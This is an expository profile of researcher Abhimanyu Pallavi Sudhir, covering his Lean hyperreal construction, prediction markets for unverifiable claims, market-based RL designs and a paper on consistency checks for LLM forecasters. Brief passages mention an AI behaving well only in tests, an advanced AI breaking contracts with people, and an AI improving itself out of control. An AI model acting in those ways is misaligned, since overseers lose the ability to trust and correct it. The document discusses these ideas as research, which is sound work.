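# Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir: education, research and route into AI alignment

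## Education, early mathematics and the post at Warwick

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Warwick, in England. On his department page, he says he is interested in "stuff at the intersection of markets and AI". Before Warwick, he studied mathematics as an undergraduate at Imperial College London, where he wrote proofs that a computer could check.

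Much of the later work concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Part of that problem is scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to judge AI work they could not check unaided. Pallavi Sudhir approaches it through economics, starting with prediction markets, where people trade assets that pay out if a stated claim proves true. Suppose an asset that pays £1 if a bill becomes law is trading at 30p. The price is then an estimate that the bill has about a 30% chance of becoming law.

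### Imperial and the Xena Project

Most of what is on record about the undergraduate years comes from Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and professor at Imperial. *The future of mathematics?* (Buzzard, 2019), his slides for a talk at Microsoft Research, names Pallavi Sudhir among twelve Imperial mathematics undergraduates whose work had gone into the library of a program called Lean. The slides give no degree or graduation year, and the Warwick page gives no start date or supervisor.

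Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Users write definitions and arguments in a formal language, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before. Volunteers write its shared library of checked mathematics, mathlib, and for a few years Imperial students were a noticeable group among them. In 2017 Buzzard started the Xena Project, a blog and Thursday-night club, to teach undergraduates Lean while they used it on the mathematics they were learning. A crowd came that October, but according to the slides nobody knew what they were doing, including Buzzard, and only two students stayed. In the summer of 2018 Imperial paid for a project with 20 undergraduates, and that October's newcomers stayed longer. By September 2019 the students had formalised Sylow's theorems on finite groups and the fundamental theorem of algebra, among many other results.

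The club's organisers wanted the main results of Imperial's pure mathematics courses in mathlib. According to the Xena Project page, the next step was, broadly, to show the database to an AI and see if it could become an expert. It is unknown whether this influenced Pallavi Sudhir's later choice of field.

The earliest dated record of his work in Lean is from 6 May 2019, when Buzzard (2019) mentioned on the Lean community's chat forum that Pallavi Sudhir had written up the solutions to the previous year's exam in Lean. One question asked for a proof that every reflexive relation on a two-element set is transitive. A relation is reflexive if each element is related to itself, and transitive if, whenever a is related to b and b to c, a is also related to c. In a two-element set, at least two of a, b and c must be equal. If a = b or b = c, then a is related to c by assumption, and if a = c,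 then a is related to c because the relation is reflexive.

Pallavi Sudhir had proved this for one particular two-element set, Lean's built-in "fin 2". On paper that would be enough, since any two-element set is a relabelling of any other. In Lean somebody has to transfer the result to other two-element sets explicitly, and much of the work in formal mathematics is of this kind. Buzzard was asking the forum for a clean way to make the transfer.

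### The hyperreal numbers

His larger contribution was mathlib's first construction of the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely small and infinitely large ones. Early calculus relied on infinitesimals without a proper account of what they were. Baur (2022), in *The Appeal of Nonstandard Analysis*, dates the attempt to make them rigorous to the early 1960s.

The construction in mathlib starts with all infinite sequences of real numbers, added and multiplied term by term. The entry *nonstandard analysis* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, follows the same standard approach. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes (5, 5, 5, ...). The sequences are not yet a usable number system, because (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) times (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is zero although neither factor is, which makes it impossible to divide by either one.

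The solution is to fix a rule for which sets of positions count as "large". No finite set is large. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is also large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. Mathematicians call such a rule a free ultrafilter. Two sequences stand for the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, and one hyperreal is less than another if its terms are smaller on a large set of positions. In the awkward example, either the set of even positions or the set of odd positions is large, so one of the two sequences equals 0 and the other equals 1.

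Mathlib's *Construction of the hyperreal numbers as an ultraproduct of real sequences*, the documentation for the file, includes a sample of each new kind of number:

- ω = (0, 1, 2, 3, ...)
- ε = (0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...)

The terms of ω exceed any given real number, such as a million, at all but finitely many positions, so ω is greater than every real number. By the same reasoning, ε is greater than zero but less than every positive real. Multiplying the two gives (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), which differs from the constant sequence 1 only in the first place, so ωε = 1.

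The hyperreals are attractive for calculus because every finite hyperreal lies infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part, so derivatives can be found without taking limits. For example, ((x + ε)² − x²)/ε simplifies to 2x + ε, and its standard part, 2x, is the derivative of x².

In a forum thread from 8 March, *hyperreal.lean in math lib*, Stanescu (2020) asked why the file gave infinite numbers a standard part of 0 when textbooks leave it undefined. Buzzard explained that this is a convention throughout the library, where 1/0 is also 0. It can't be used to prove anything false, because the theorems state the conditions that the definitions leave out. Stanescu then asked whether the hyperreals might make continuity easier to handle. Buzzard thought Pallavi Sudhir had originally planned to use them for continuity and differentiability, but that a technical issue with "meta-level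 reasoning" had prevented this. Pallavi Sudhir replied, "You need the transfer theorem. Although it can probably be accomplished using tactics."

### The transfer theorem

By the transfer theorem, a first-order statement is true of the real numbers exactly when it is true of the hyperreals. "First-order" means that "every" and "some" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. "Every positive number has a square root" is first-order, so it also holds for the hyperreals. A positive hyperreal is given by a sequence whose terms are positive on a large set of positions. Replacing each positive term with its square root and every other term with 0 gives a square root of the hyperreal, because the square of the new sequence agrees with the original on a large set, which is all that equality requires.

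The general result is Łoś's theorem, that a first-order statement is true of the hyperreals exactly when it is true at a large set of positions. The proof starts with simple statements and builds up to complicated ones. "And" works because the intersection of two large sets is large, and "not" works because exactly one of a set and its complement is large. For "some", one picks a suitable number at each position, as with the square roots.

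A statement about sets can hold for the reals but fail for the hyperreals. Every non-empty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but the set of infinitesimals in the hyperreals has 1 as an upper bound and no least upper bound. If the least upper bound b were infinitesimal, 2b would be a larger infinitesimal. If b weren't infinitesimal, b/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

The derivative of x² needed only algebra, but nearly every theorem of calculus by infinitesimals needs transfer. For example, suppose a function f is continuous at a in the ordinary sense, so that for every positive real tolerance there is a positive real distance d such that f(x) is within the tolerance of f(a) whenever x is within d of a. This definition covers only real x, and transfer extends it to hyperreal x. If x is infinitely close to a, it is within every such d of a, so f(x) is within every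 positive real tolerance of f(a) and is therefore infinitely close to it.

Transfer is awkward to formalize in Lean because it is a theorem about sentences, while most theorems in mathlib are about things like numbers. One option is to encode sentences as mathematical objects, prove the theorem about the encodings, and translate every claim in and out. Another option, which avoids this encoding, is to write a tactic, a small program that constructs proofs for the user. Given a particular statement, a transfer tactic would construct a proof that the statement carries over, without ever proving the general theorem.

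Pallavi Sudhir's "probably" has held up fairly well. Yang (2022), in *ideas to formalize non-standard analysis*, raised the same idea two and a half years later, and Anatole Dedecker, another Lean user, replied with an attempt at such a tactic. Dedecker wrote that it had seemed doable before boredom set in. Yang used some of that code in a proof that, when a sequence converges, the standard part of its value at the infinite position ω is the limit, but left a gap at the step the tactic was meant to handle. This is encouraging, though well short of a tool that people could rely on for calculus. Another contributor, Aaron Anderson, had by then formalised Łoś's theorem, and warned that the painful part of the encoding route would be showing that the statements one cares about are first-order. Mathlib's 2026 documentation still lists the transfer principle for hyperreals under "Todo".

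### What became of the file

Other people made some use of the work. Singh (2024) modelled the definitions of infinite whole numbers in *hypernaturals* on the file. But the work remained largely peripheral to the library, and Buzzard remarked in the 2022 thread that hyperreals "haven't been given much love in mathlib".

In *Generalizing the Hyperreal API*, Violeta Hernández (2025) proposed in December to cut the 700-line file in half. Most of the file dealt with notions such as "infinite", "infinitesimal" and "standard part", which Pallavi Sudhir's construction had tied to the hyperreals. These notions make sense in any ordered number system with infinitely large elements, including the surreal numbers, which interested Hernández. The replacement sorts numbers into classes by order of magnitude, so that 3 and 500 share a class while ω and ε are each in a different one. A number is infinite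 if its class is larger in magnitude than the class of 1, and infinitesimal if its class is smaller.

The old definitions carry deprecation labels, dated 5 January 2026, that point users to the general versions. Several include the note "Do not use". Hernández proposed keeping little that is specific to the hyperreals beyond their construction and some basic facts about it. The ideas are still in the library. Mathlib's *Standard part function* is the same rounding operation, now available for any such number system.

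A month later, in February, Hernández (2026) returned to the subject in *Non-standard analysis*, asking whether the hyperreals deserved a fuller theory but ruling out a second version of calculus because mathlib already had one. That more or less ends the original plan. Mirek Olšák, another Lean user, suggested testing any new system by proving that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. The proof samples the interval at an infinite whole number of points, chooses the point with the highest value, and rounds that point to a real number. It relies on transfer throughout because it treats an infinite collection of points as if it were finite.

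One contributor to the thread wondered where "hyperfilter", the odd name in mathlib for the ultrafilter in the construction, came from. Olšák traced it to Pallavi Sudhir's first version. Some participants thought it a poor name, and Hernández offered to deprecate it as well. Olšák later guessed that Pallavi Sudhir had avoided "ultrafilter" because, in Lean's naming style at the time, it would have clashed with an existing term.

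In the same thread, Buzzard confirmed supervising the project as a non-expert in the subject, and agreed that such old undergraduate code could do with "some spring cleaning". This wasn't a verdict against the work, since Buzzard had been encouraging students to formalise any mathematics they liked and admitted to having no better idea of how to do this piece. Buzzard recalled the project as being from 2017, but the 2019 slides list only Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau as students who lasted from that first autumn, so 2018 or 2019 seems more likely.

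### Warwick

There is little record of Pallavi Sudhir's move from mathematics at Imperial to computer science at Warwick. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, reproduces a GitHub profile that lists Pallavi Sudhir as a "CS PhD student" at Warwick and links to a personal site and a blog called The Winding Number. The description is the same on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI.

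Pallavi Sudhir has kept some interest in mathematics. His Warwick page lists a reformulation of probability theory among his low-priority interests and mentions an unfinished series of articles on quantum mechanics. On LessWrong, he has compared homomorphisms, the structure-preserving maps of algebra, with the growth of entropy in physics. For example, replacing whole numbers with their remainders on division by 4 makes 1 and 5 the same, so the false equation 2 + 3 = 1 becomes true, but no true equation becomes false. In his view, such a map can destroy information but never create it, and the one-element group, in which all distinctions are lost, is the counterpart of heat death. He offers this as an informal analogy, and it is probably best taken that way.

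The stages of the career that these records confirm are:

- May 2019: Pallavi Sudhir has written up Imperial exam solutions in Lean.
- September 2019: Buzzard names him among the Imperial mathematics undergraduates with work in mathlib.
- March 2020: his hyperreal file is in mathlib, and he discusses the missing transfer theorem on the Lean forum.
- Start date not given: doctoral study in computer science at Warwick.

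## Markets for claims that can never be settled

Two papers with Long Tran-Thanh, from 2024 and 2025, set the direction of Pallavi Sudhir's research at Warwick. Tran-Thanh is a professor in the same department and, according to HUN-REN's *Long Tran-Thanh*, a profile from the Hungarian Research Network, its deputy head and director of research. The University of Warwick's *Turing Fellows* page gives his topics as online learning, game theory, multi-agent systems and "incentive engineering", which broadly means designing rules that lead self-interested participants to do something useful. The university's *Open Positions* page lists collective choice and economic networks among the wider group's topics, which suits a student interested in markets and AI. Tran-Thanh also co-wrote the 2026 paper on information markets, though it isn't clear from the papers whether he supervises the doctorate.

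### Why a market needs an ending

A prediction market works because its operator eventually settles the claim and the assets pay out. If traders know this will never happen, they buy only in the hope of selling to someone else, and the price need not have anything to do with the claim.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) uses two examples to show that a market doesn't need a fixed settlement date. "Bob will die" is verifiable because, if it is true, it will eventually be confirmed, so an asset that pays $1 when Bob dies works. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable. It can never be confirmed, but Bob's death would refute it, so the market can pay out the dollar at once and demand it back if Bob dies. A trader who thinks Bob has a 2% chance of being immortal has a 2% chance of keeping the dollar, and should pay 2 cents for the asset (ignoring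 interest on the dollar).

Many claims can be neither verified nor falsified. A very old man doesn't disprove "All men will be mortal", because he may still die, and no number of deaths confirms it if new men keep being born. Real markets tend to be on a substitute question that can be settled, such as whether anyone will publish a proof of a mathematical claim by 2030, but the claim can be true even if no one ever proves it.

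The paper covers claims in first-order logic. It builds them from basic facts that a finite check can settle, using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". The arithmetical hierarchy sorts these claims by how many times "for every" and "there exists" alternate. Logicians label a claim Σ if it opens with "there exists" and Π if it opens with "for every", and add a number for its layer.

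| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an x | Bob will die (on some day x) |
| Π1 | for every x | Bob is immortal (alive on every day x) |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that for every y | there will be an immortal man |
| Π2 | for every x there is a y | all men will be mortal |
| Π3 | for every x there is a y such that for every z | a given sequence grows without limit |

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. The claim that they never run out is a Π2 sentence: "for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n". Finding more pairs doesn't confirm it, and a long gap doesn't refute it, because the next pair may lie further on. A limit on the search, such as "between n and n² + 10", would make the sentence falsifiable. Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy*, a plain-language guide, explains that a "there exists" with a computable limit doesn't raise a sentence's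 level in the hierarchy, because a finite search can replace it.

An asset can have the wrong value every day if it pays according to whether a claim holds within a finite window of numbers, even if the window widens daily. The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes requires a pair above every number. In the window up to 1,000, it requires a pair above 1,000, which the window doesn't contain. The asset is therefore worth $0 every day, even if the claim is true. The paper's own example shows the opposite error. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it holds in every finite window because each window has a largest number.

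Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once the market includes sentences with four layers, no computable formula can give daily values that tend to $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one. "The value tends to $1" is a three-layer sentence, because it means that for every margin there is a day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of $1. A working formula would therefore turn every four-layer sentence into an equivalent three-layer one, which contradicts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski.

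### The verifier and the falsifier

Their alternative, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, is to have the two sides of a bet play a game. The Verifier wants the sentence to be true and the Falsifier wants it to be false. When the sentence opens with "there exists", the Verifier chooses a number. When it opens with "for every", the Falsifier does. Each choice removes a quantifier until only a statement that can be checked remains, and the winner gets $1.

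In financial terms, the same bet gives the owner of "there is an x" an option to swap it for the same claim about numbers they choose, and the owner of "for every x" an obligation to swap it for the claim about numbers their opponent chooses.

The price is what traders will pay to play. In *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a plainer version of the paper for LessWrong, Pallavi Sudhir describes each trade as two bettors pooling $p and $(1 − p), with the winner taking the lot. For the twin prime sentence at a price of 90 cents, a game might go as follows:

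1. One trader pays 90 cents to be the Verifier, and another pays 10 cents to be the Falsifier.
2. The sentence opens with "for every n", so the Falsifier moves first and chooses 1,000. The Verifier now owns "there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000".
3. The Verifier may pass for a while to search, and then chooses 1,019.
4. The remaining claim is that 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. A computer confirms it, and the Verifier collects $1, for a profit of 10 cents. The Falsifier loses 10 cents.

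If the Verifier had carelessly chosen 1,009, the 90 cents would have gone to the Falsifier, because 1,011 is 3 × 337.

The bet ended without anyone having to prove anything about twin primes in general, but its outcome depended on how well people played. Suppose the sentence is false and the last pair is somewhere beyond a trillion. A Falsifier who rightly doubts the sentence but doesn't know where the pairs stop may choose 1,000 and lose.

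Pallavi Sudhir accepts this and reads the price as the probability that the market's participants will *construct* winning moves. The forum post connects this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that to show something exists, you have to be able to produce it. On this reading, difficulty in finding an example counts against the claim that one exists.

The paper softens this a little by changing Hintikka's rules so that a move can be any finite set of numbers, only one of which has to work for the Verifier. This helps when you know that one of two candidates is right but not which. For example, a well-known proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Either √2 to the power √2 is rational, and is itself an example, or it is irrational, and raising it to the power √2 gives 2. The proof doesn't show which case holds, but a player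 can submit both candidates.

### What the paper proves

The theorems concern an idealized market in which the traders are programs. Every program that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time eventually joins with a small sum of money and can spend only what it has. The price of each sentence is the one at which demand for the sentence equals demand for its negation. A program "exploits" the market if its cash can grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

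No trading program can grow its wealth forever. If one did, the traders' combined wealth would also grow forever, because no other trader's wealth can fall below zero. But together the traders hold equal amounts of every sentence and its negation, and their players on one side face their players on the other, so they win exactly as many games as they lose.

Every price therefore converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a program could keep buying low and selling high. The main theorem is that the price tends to $1 if some program playing the Verifier can beat every program playing the Falsifier, since otherwise that program could keep buying the sentence cheaply and winning. The price tends to $0 if the roles are reversed.

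The price of the twin prime sentence should end up at the right answer whether the sentence is true or false. If it is true, the Verifier can win by searching upwards from whatever number the Falsifier chooses. If it is false, the market includes a program that always plays a number beyond the last pair, though nobody knows which program it is. The theorem does not establish when the price will reach the right answer, and by its own account the forum post has no good results on how prices behave before then.

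The guarantee starts to fail at three layers. The sentence "for every program there is a number of steps by which it has stopped, if it ever stops" is plainly true, but a Verifier program that could always name such a number could also work out which programs ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The Falsifier cannot be sure of winning either, because a suitable number exists for any program it picks. The theorem therefore does not determine what price the market would settle on. This is a limitation because the paper's suggested practical use is for statistical questions about long-run distributions, which are Π3 sentences.

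Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the result "somewhat weak" because it doesn't cover such cases. They also note that the final prices can't be ordinary probabilities. In probability theory, the chance that some number has a property is the limit of the chances that some number up to 10, up to 100 and so on has it. If the market's prices always obeyed this rule, that would contradict the impossibility result.

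The short proof of the main theorem also seems to skip a step. In the paper's game, players can pass while they compute, and there is no deadline. A Falsifier who expects to lose the twin prime game could pass forever, and the Verifier would never collect. In one version of the game in the forum post, a missing move counts as a loss. A rule like that would probably fix the problem but put players who need time to think at some disadvantage.

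Another difficulty is that in a real market the price would partly reflect the Verifier's computing costs, since searching for enormous primes costs far more than naming a large number. The paper suggests a separate market in which traders buy players' services, so that this cost can be added back to the probability estimate.

### Logical induction and self-resolving markets

The earlier work most similar to this is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is also a market of programs with a theorem that no trader can exploit it, but it pays out on a sentence when a chosen formal theory proves it. Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove still get sensible prices, because the market values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs so far. A sentence and its negation are together worth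 $1 under each of these assignments.

The objection to this that I find most convincing is about trust in the theory.

Logical induction takes a formal theory as its source of truth, which leaves open why anyone should believe that theory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like the answer to be "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market". In their design, a program that reasons from a theory makes or loses money like any other trader. They also object that logical induction ignores the relationship between "5 has the property" and "some number has the property". This seems too strong, since any ordinary theory proves that the first implies the second, and prices must then reflect that.

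*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays forecasters without knowing the true outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as one in ten, which would give ten forecasts on average. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, which stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most information.

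Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and you raise it to 70%. Under the paper's logarithmic scoring rule, you gain about 0.17 units if the final forecast is 80%, and lose about 0.26 if it is 30%. Honest forecasting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, provided that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the truth. If they have all read the same mistaken newspaper article, the last forecaster is likely to be mistaken too.

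This design can handle questions such as whether a policy worked or a post is misinformation, which the Verifier and Falsifier can't break down into checkable facts. Its drawback is that it pays forecasters for agreeing with a person, whereas a checkable fact always settles the Verifier and Falsifier's game.

Pallavi Sudhir also wants markets to cover claims that can never be settled, such as the paper's example, "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will settle it, but it is connected to things people can observe, such as whether office supplies go missing after you hire Bob. A market that could work out which hidden facts are worth betting on, and then settle the bets, would do much the same job as an intelligent agent. The forum post gives this as the real reason for the work, but Pallavi Sudhir now lists it on the Warwick page as deferred for lack of time.

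### Agents with markets inside them

The forum post also states a broader aim, to describe all of AI in terms of markets "so that alignment becomes an antitrust problem". *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) takes up the first part of this aim. It proposes building a reinforcement learning (RL) program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, out of many small programs that trade with each other. The paper appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas Track, for speculative work, of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

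In a "deep market", the sub-agents bid at each step for the right to act. The winner pays the previous winner, changes the state of the world, collects any reward and then sells the right to the next bidder. Suppose there is a £10 reward for turning a log into a table. One sub-agent pays £6 for control of the log and saws it into planks. Another pays £8 for control of the planks, builds the table and collects the £10. Each makes £2, so the sawing earns money even though the reward comes later. Sub-agents that bid too much go broke, and competition pushes bids towards the total reward that a good sub-agent can expect from that point on.

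The authors say this part is close to existing work, which goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of 1999. They believe the new part is the wide market, which divides the state of the world into "goods". In the older scheme, whoever buys the right to act has to put a value on the whole world. In a wide market, a sub-agent that makes nails can buy some iron and ignore everything else, and many sub-agents can work at once.

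This makes trading much harder. A buyer may want iron only if coal is also cheap, and finding prices that suit everyone is often computationally intractable. It is also unclear how to divide a world that the sub-agents can only partly observe. The paper assumes a procedure that finds the prices and allocations, so the wide market is more a specification than a working algorithm.

The paper does establish a link with neural networks, the layered systems of adjustable numbers behind most current AI. If an extra kilogram of iron lets a sub-agent make 20 more nails at 10p each and 2 more hinges at £1 each, it should offer up to £4 for the iron. Repeating this calculation from the final consumers back to the raw materials gives a price for every good. Backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a neural network, applies the same calculation, known as the chain rule, to trace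 the final error back through the layers. The result holds when sub-agents can see the whole state, prices are stable and the pattern of trade is fixed. It extends John Wentworth's 2018 observation about markets with a single chain of trades.

The paper also proves that for any network of a standard type, there is a deep market that computes the same thing. In the proof, each layer is treated as the action of one sub-agent, and only the sub-agents whose numbers match the network's are given money. Markets therefore generalize such networks in the sense that they can represent them. The proof doesn't show that a market could learn one, because the right numbers are put in by hand.

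The rest of the paper is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. The authors expect markets to spend more steps on harder problems, whereas an ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation for each output. They acknowledge that models such as OpenAI's o1 also address this limit, by writing out intermediate reasoning. They also hope that people could correct any part of a market-based system by adding a trader who profits if the change is an improvement, but say that this needs formal results.

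The main obstacle is efficiency. Backpropagation indicates which way to adjust each number, while a market has to try sub-agents more or less blindly and keep many more of them in memory than it ends up using. The paper suggests hybrids of the two methods and promises a Python library for experiments. It also suggests that using language models as the sub-agents would be more feasible in the near term. Each model would bid to add a step to a shared chain of reasoning, with human feedback as the final reward. The paper briefly suggests that language models could also run "information markets" to improve the human feedback that developers use to train AI.

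## The turn to alignment: forum arguments and joint research

Pallavi Sudhir's early questions on LessWrong were mostly about logic and decision theory. *Goedelian logic*, a list of forum posts on the subject, dates "Godel in second-order logic?" to 26 July 2020. Pallavi Sudhir's forum profile also lists "Utility functions without a maximum" and "A way to beat superrational/EDT agents?" Of the early titles, "Political Roko's basilisk" comes closest to AI, as it is named after a thought experiment about a vengeful AI.

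An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. A superrational agent also assumes that anyone who reasons identically will make the same choice. *Hacking Evidential Decision Theory*, an August 2020 post on The Winding Number, describes two puzzles in which such agents do badly, one of which comes from a forum user called Psy-Kosh.

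Ten identical agents share their money. If a fair coin lands heads, nine of them go to green rooms and one to a red room. If it lands tails, one goes to a green room and nine to red rooms. The agents in green rooms then get an offer. If they all accept, the group wins £1 for every agent in a green room and loses £3 for every agent in a red one, a net gain of £6 on heads and a net loss of £26 on tails. Before the flip, accepting has an expected loss of £10, so the agents should plan to refuse. But an agent who wakes up in a green room thinks heads is 90% likely, which gives an expected gain of 0.9 × £6 − 0.1 × £26 = £2.80. The agents all reason the same way, so they all accept.

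The post concludes that superrationality "is not good enough". Committing before the flip would avoid the loss, but under evidential decision theory an agent in a green room has no reason to keep the commitment.

By 2024 Pallavi Sudhir was writing about alignment. In a short post called "current LLMs vs dangerous AIs", he argued that most alignment research on large language models (LLMs) was hard to tell apart from ordinary work on making them more useful. Alignment originally meant dealing with an AI that has harmful aims of its own. In his view, language models had no such aims, so research on aligning them was "probably moot".

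The post quotes Pallavi Sudhir's application to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, without giving the outcome. In the application, Pallavi Sudhir expected the important failures to come from agents, meaning programs that call a language model repeatedly, keep long-term memories and can change their own habits. Pallavi Sudhir thought these failures would become serious, and solvable, only once the agents had objectives. The claim that researchers could solve them only then is doubtful. Waiting would leave little time to find a solution, and researchers can practise on imitations of a badly behaved AI in the meantime, as Pallavi Sudhir went on to do in 2025.

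### Two arguments about strategy

In July 2024, Pallavi Sudhir argued on LessWrong that people worried about alignment shouldn't ally with people who oppose AI for other reasons, such as privacy, racism, misinformation or jobs. In Pallavi Sudhir's view, alignment research is a "luxury good" to AI companies, so they would cut it first in response to general costs and regulations (a claim Pallavi Sudhir called hyperbolic). The other causes also already attracted far more researchers and money, some of which could have gone to alignment. Pallavi Sudhir preferred to make the specific danger expensive, for example through "foom liability", which would make developers legally liable for an AI that rapidly improves itself out of control.

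One reader found this plausible but asked for numbers, which the argument needs because it depends on what companies would cut. A company that has to stop its models from spreading misinformation might even hire people whose methods also help with alignment.

Matthew Barnett (2022) had argued against the same alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, but was more concerned with the laws it would produce. Barnett argued that people who aren't worried about human extinction will ask for the right regulations only by coincidence, and that the wrong ones may be hard to remove. Limits on training data, for example, could deprive alignment researchers of data they need. Barnett's argument is probably easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on how companies set their budgets.

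In another short post, Pallavi Sudhir criticised "differential progress", the practice of judging research by whether it advances AI safety more than AI capabilities. The main objection was that this test ignores what would have happened anyway. So many people work on capabilities that somebody else would soon have made most of the same advances, which is less true of safety. Suppose a paper advances capabilities by ten units and safety by five, but other people would soon have produced nine of the ten and only one of the five. The paper fails the test, although its real effect is one unit of capabilities and four of safety.

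Pallavi Sudhir feared that the test would fill the field with harmless but useless work. In what he called his "more controversial opinion", this included safety research too closely tied to current systems to tell us anything about later ones. He thought a serious solution would probably involve risky things, such as imagining more powerful designs.

In the longest reply, a commenter accepted the point about what would have happened anyway, but used it to repair the test. Researchers should compare what their work adds to safety and to capabilities beyond what others would have done. The paper in the example would then pass, and the repaired test answers most of the complaint. But Pallavi Sudhir had already objected in the post that even a comparison of true values isn't a principled condition, and it is unclear why one unit of safety should make up for one unit of capabilities.

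The same reader's alignment plans sounded vague without the AI designs they were meant for, but publishing the designs might help someone build them. Private discussion was safer but left few people to find mistakes. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, another forum post, describes this as a long-standing concern among safety researchers, since most research helps with both safety and capabilities.

Others reject the premise that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same. The AI company Conjecture calls this a "dangerous argument" in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, pointing out that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition. If only one group is pursuing an idea, publishing it could bring the advance forward by years, so Pallavi Sudhir's argument works best for crowded areas of research.

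### Interests set aside for AI

The plainest evidence of a change in priorities is on the Warwick page, where Pallavi Sudhir lists interests that are "somewhat low-priority because AGI is going to be a thing soon". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The list includes probability theory, better ways to measure GDP, property rights and transaction costs, mathematical models of the state and war, and "my very sensible grammar concept". The page is undated, but the current projects it lists include the information-market work that led to the 2026 paper.

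One of the projects Pallavi Sudhir has deferred for lack of time is "anthropic alignment", or "just make AI situationally unaware", an idea Pallavi Sudhir thinks people gave up on too early. "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own position as an observer, as the agents in the green rooms were doing, and not to the company. The page doesn't develop the idea, but presumably the appeal is that an AI couldn't behave well only in tests if it couldn't tell them from real use. However, a useful AI needs to know a good deal about its situation, such as the date and the tools it has, and a capable one might work out the rest.

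In later forum comments, Pallavi Sudhir expressed little faith in simply making agreements with AIs, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking a contract than by keeping it.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

In December 2024, Pallavi Sudhir and six people outside Warwick published *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir et al., 2024), which addresses a practical problem of oversight. If AI forecasters become better than people, nobody will be able to check their long-range forecasts until it is too late to use them. The paper proposes checking whether the forecasts contradict each other. Daniel Paleka, who led the project, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who advised it, had tried this with Lukas Fluri on GPT-4 in 2023. The new paper added a common measure of how bad a contradiction is, based on how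 much money a trader could make from it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 60% chance and its negation a 60% chance as well. Treat these as the prices of a market maker who uses logarithmic scoring. A trader who moves the probability of the actual outcome from p to q receives ln(q/p), which is a loss if q is smaller than p. The trader moves both prices to 50%:

- If the claim is true, the trader loses about 0.18 on the first market, because ln(0.5/0.6) is negative. In the second market, the probability that the negation is false has gone from 40% to 50%, which earns ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22.
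- If the claim is false, the same gain and loss change places.

Either way, the profit is ln(0.25/0.24), or about 0.04. The measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee in this way. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score nearly 0.06 because the first implies an 11% chance for the negation and the second gives it 1%, a much bigger disagreement than between 50% and 40%.

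One of the ten checks requires a forecaster to give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Another tests conditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a law a 40% chance of passing if the party wins, it should give a 20% chance that both happen.

The team took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events after the tested models' training data ended. The team used GPT-4o to turn them into groups of related questions, and used other prompts to filter out groups whose questions weren't logically related as intended. They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 500 groups per check, except for OpenAI's o1-preview, which they tested on 50 per check because of its cost.

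Tramèr suggested comparing consistency with accuracy. The team measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
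|---|---|---|
| Conditional, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Overall consistency was therefore only a slightly better guide than general model quality. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional checks look the most promising because they worked on both sets of questions. But with so few models and so many checks, some high correlations would appear by chance.

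The models often gave contradictory answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the groups from forecasting sites and the rephrasing check on 56%.

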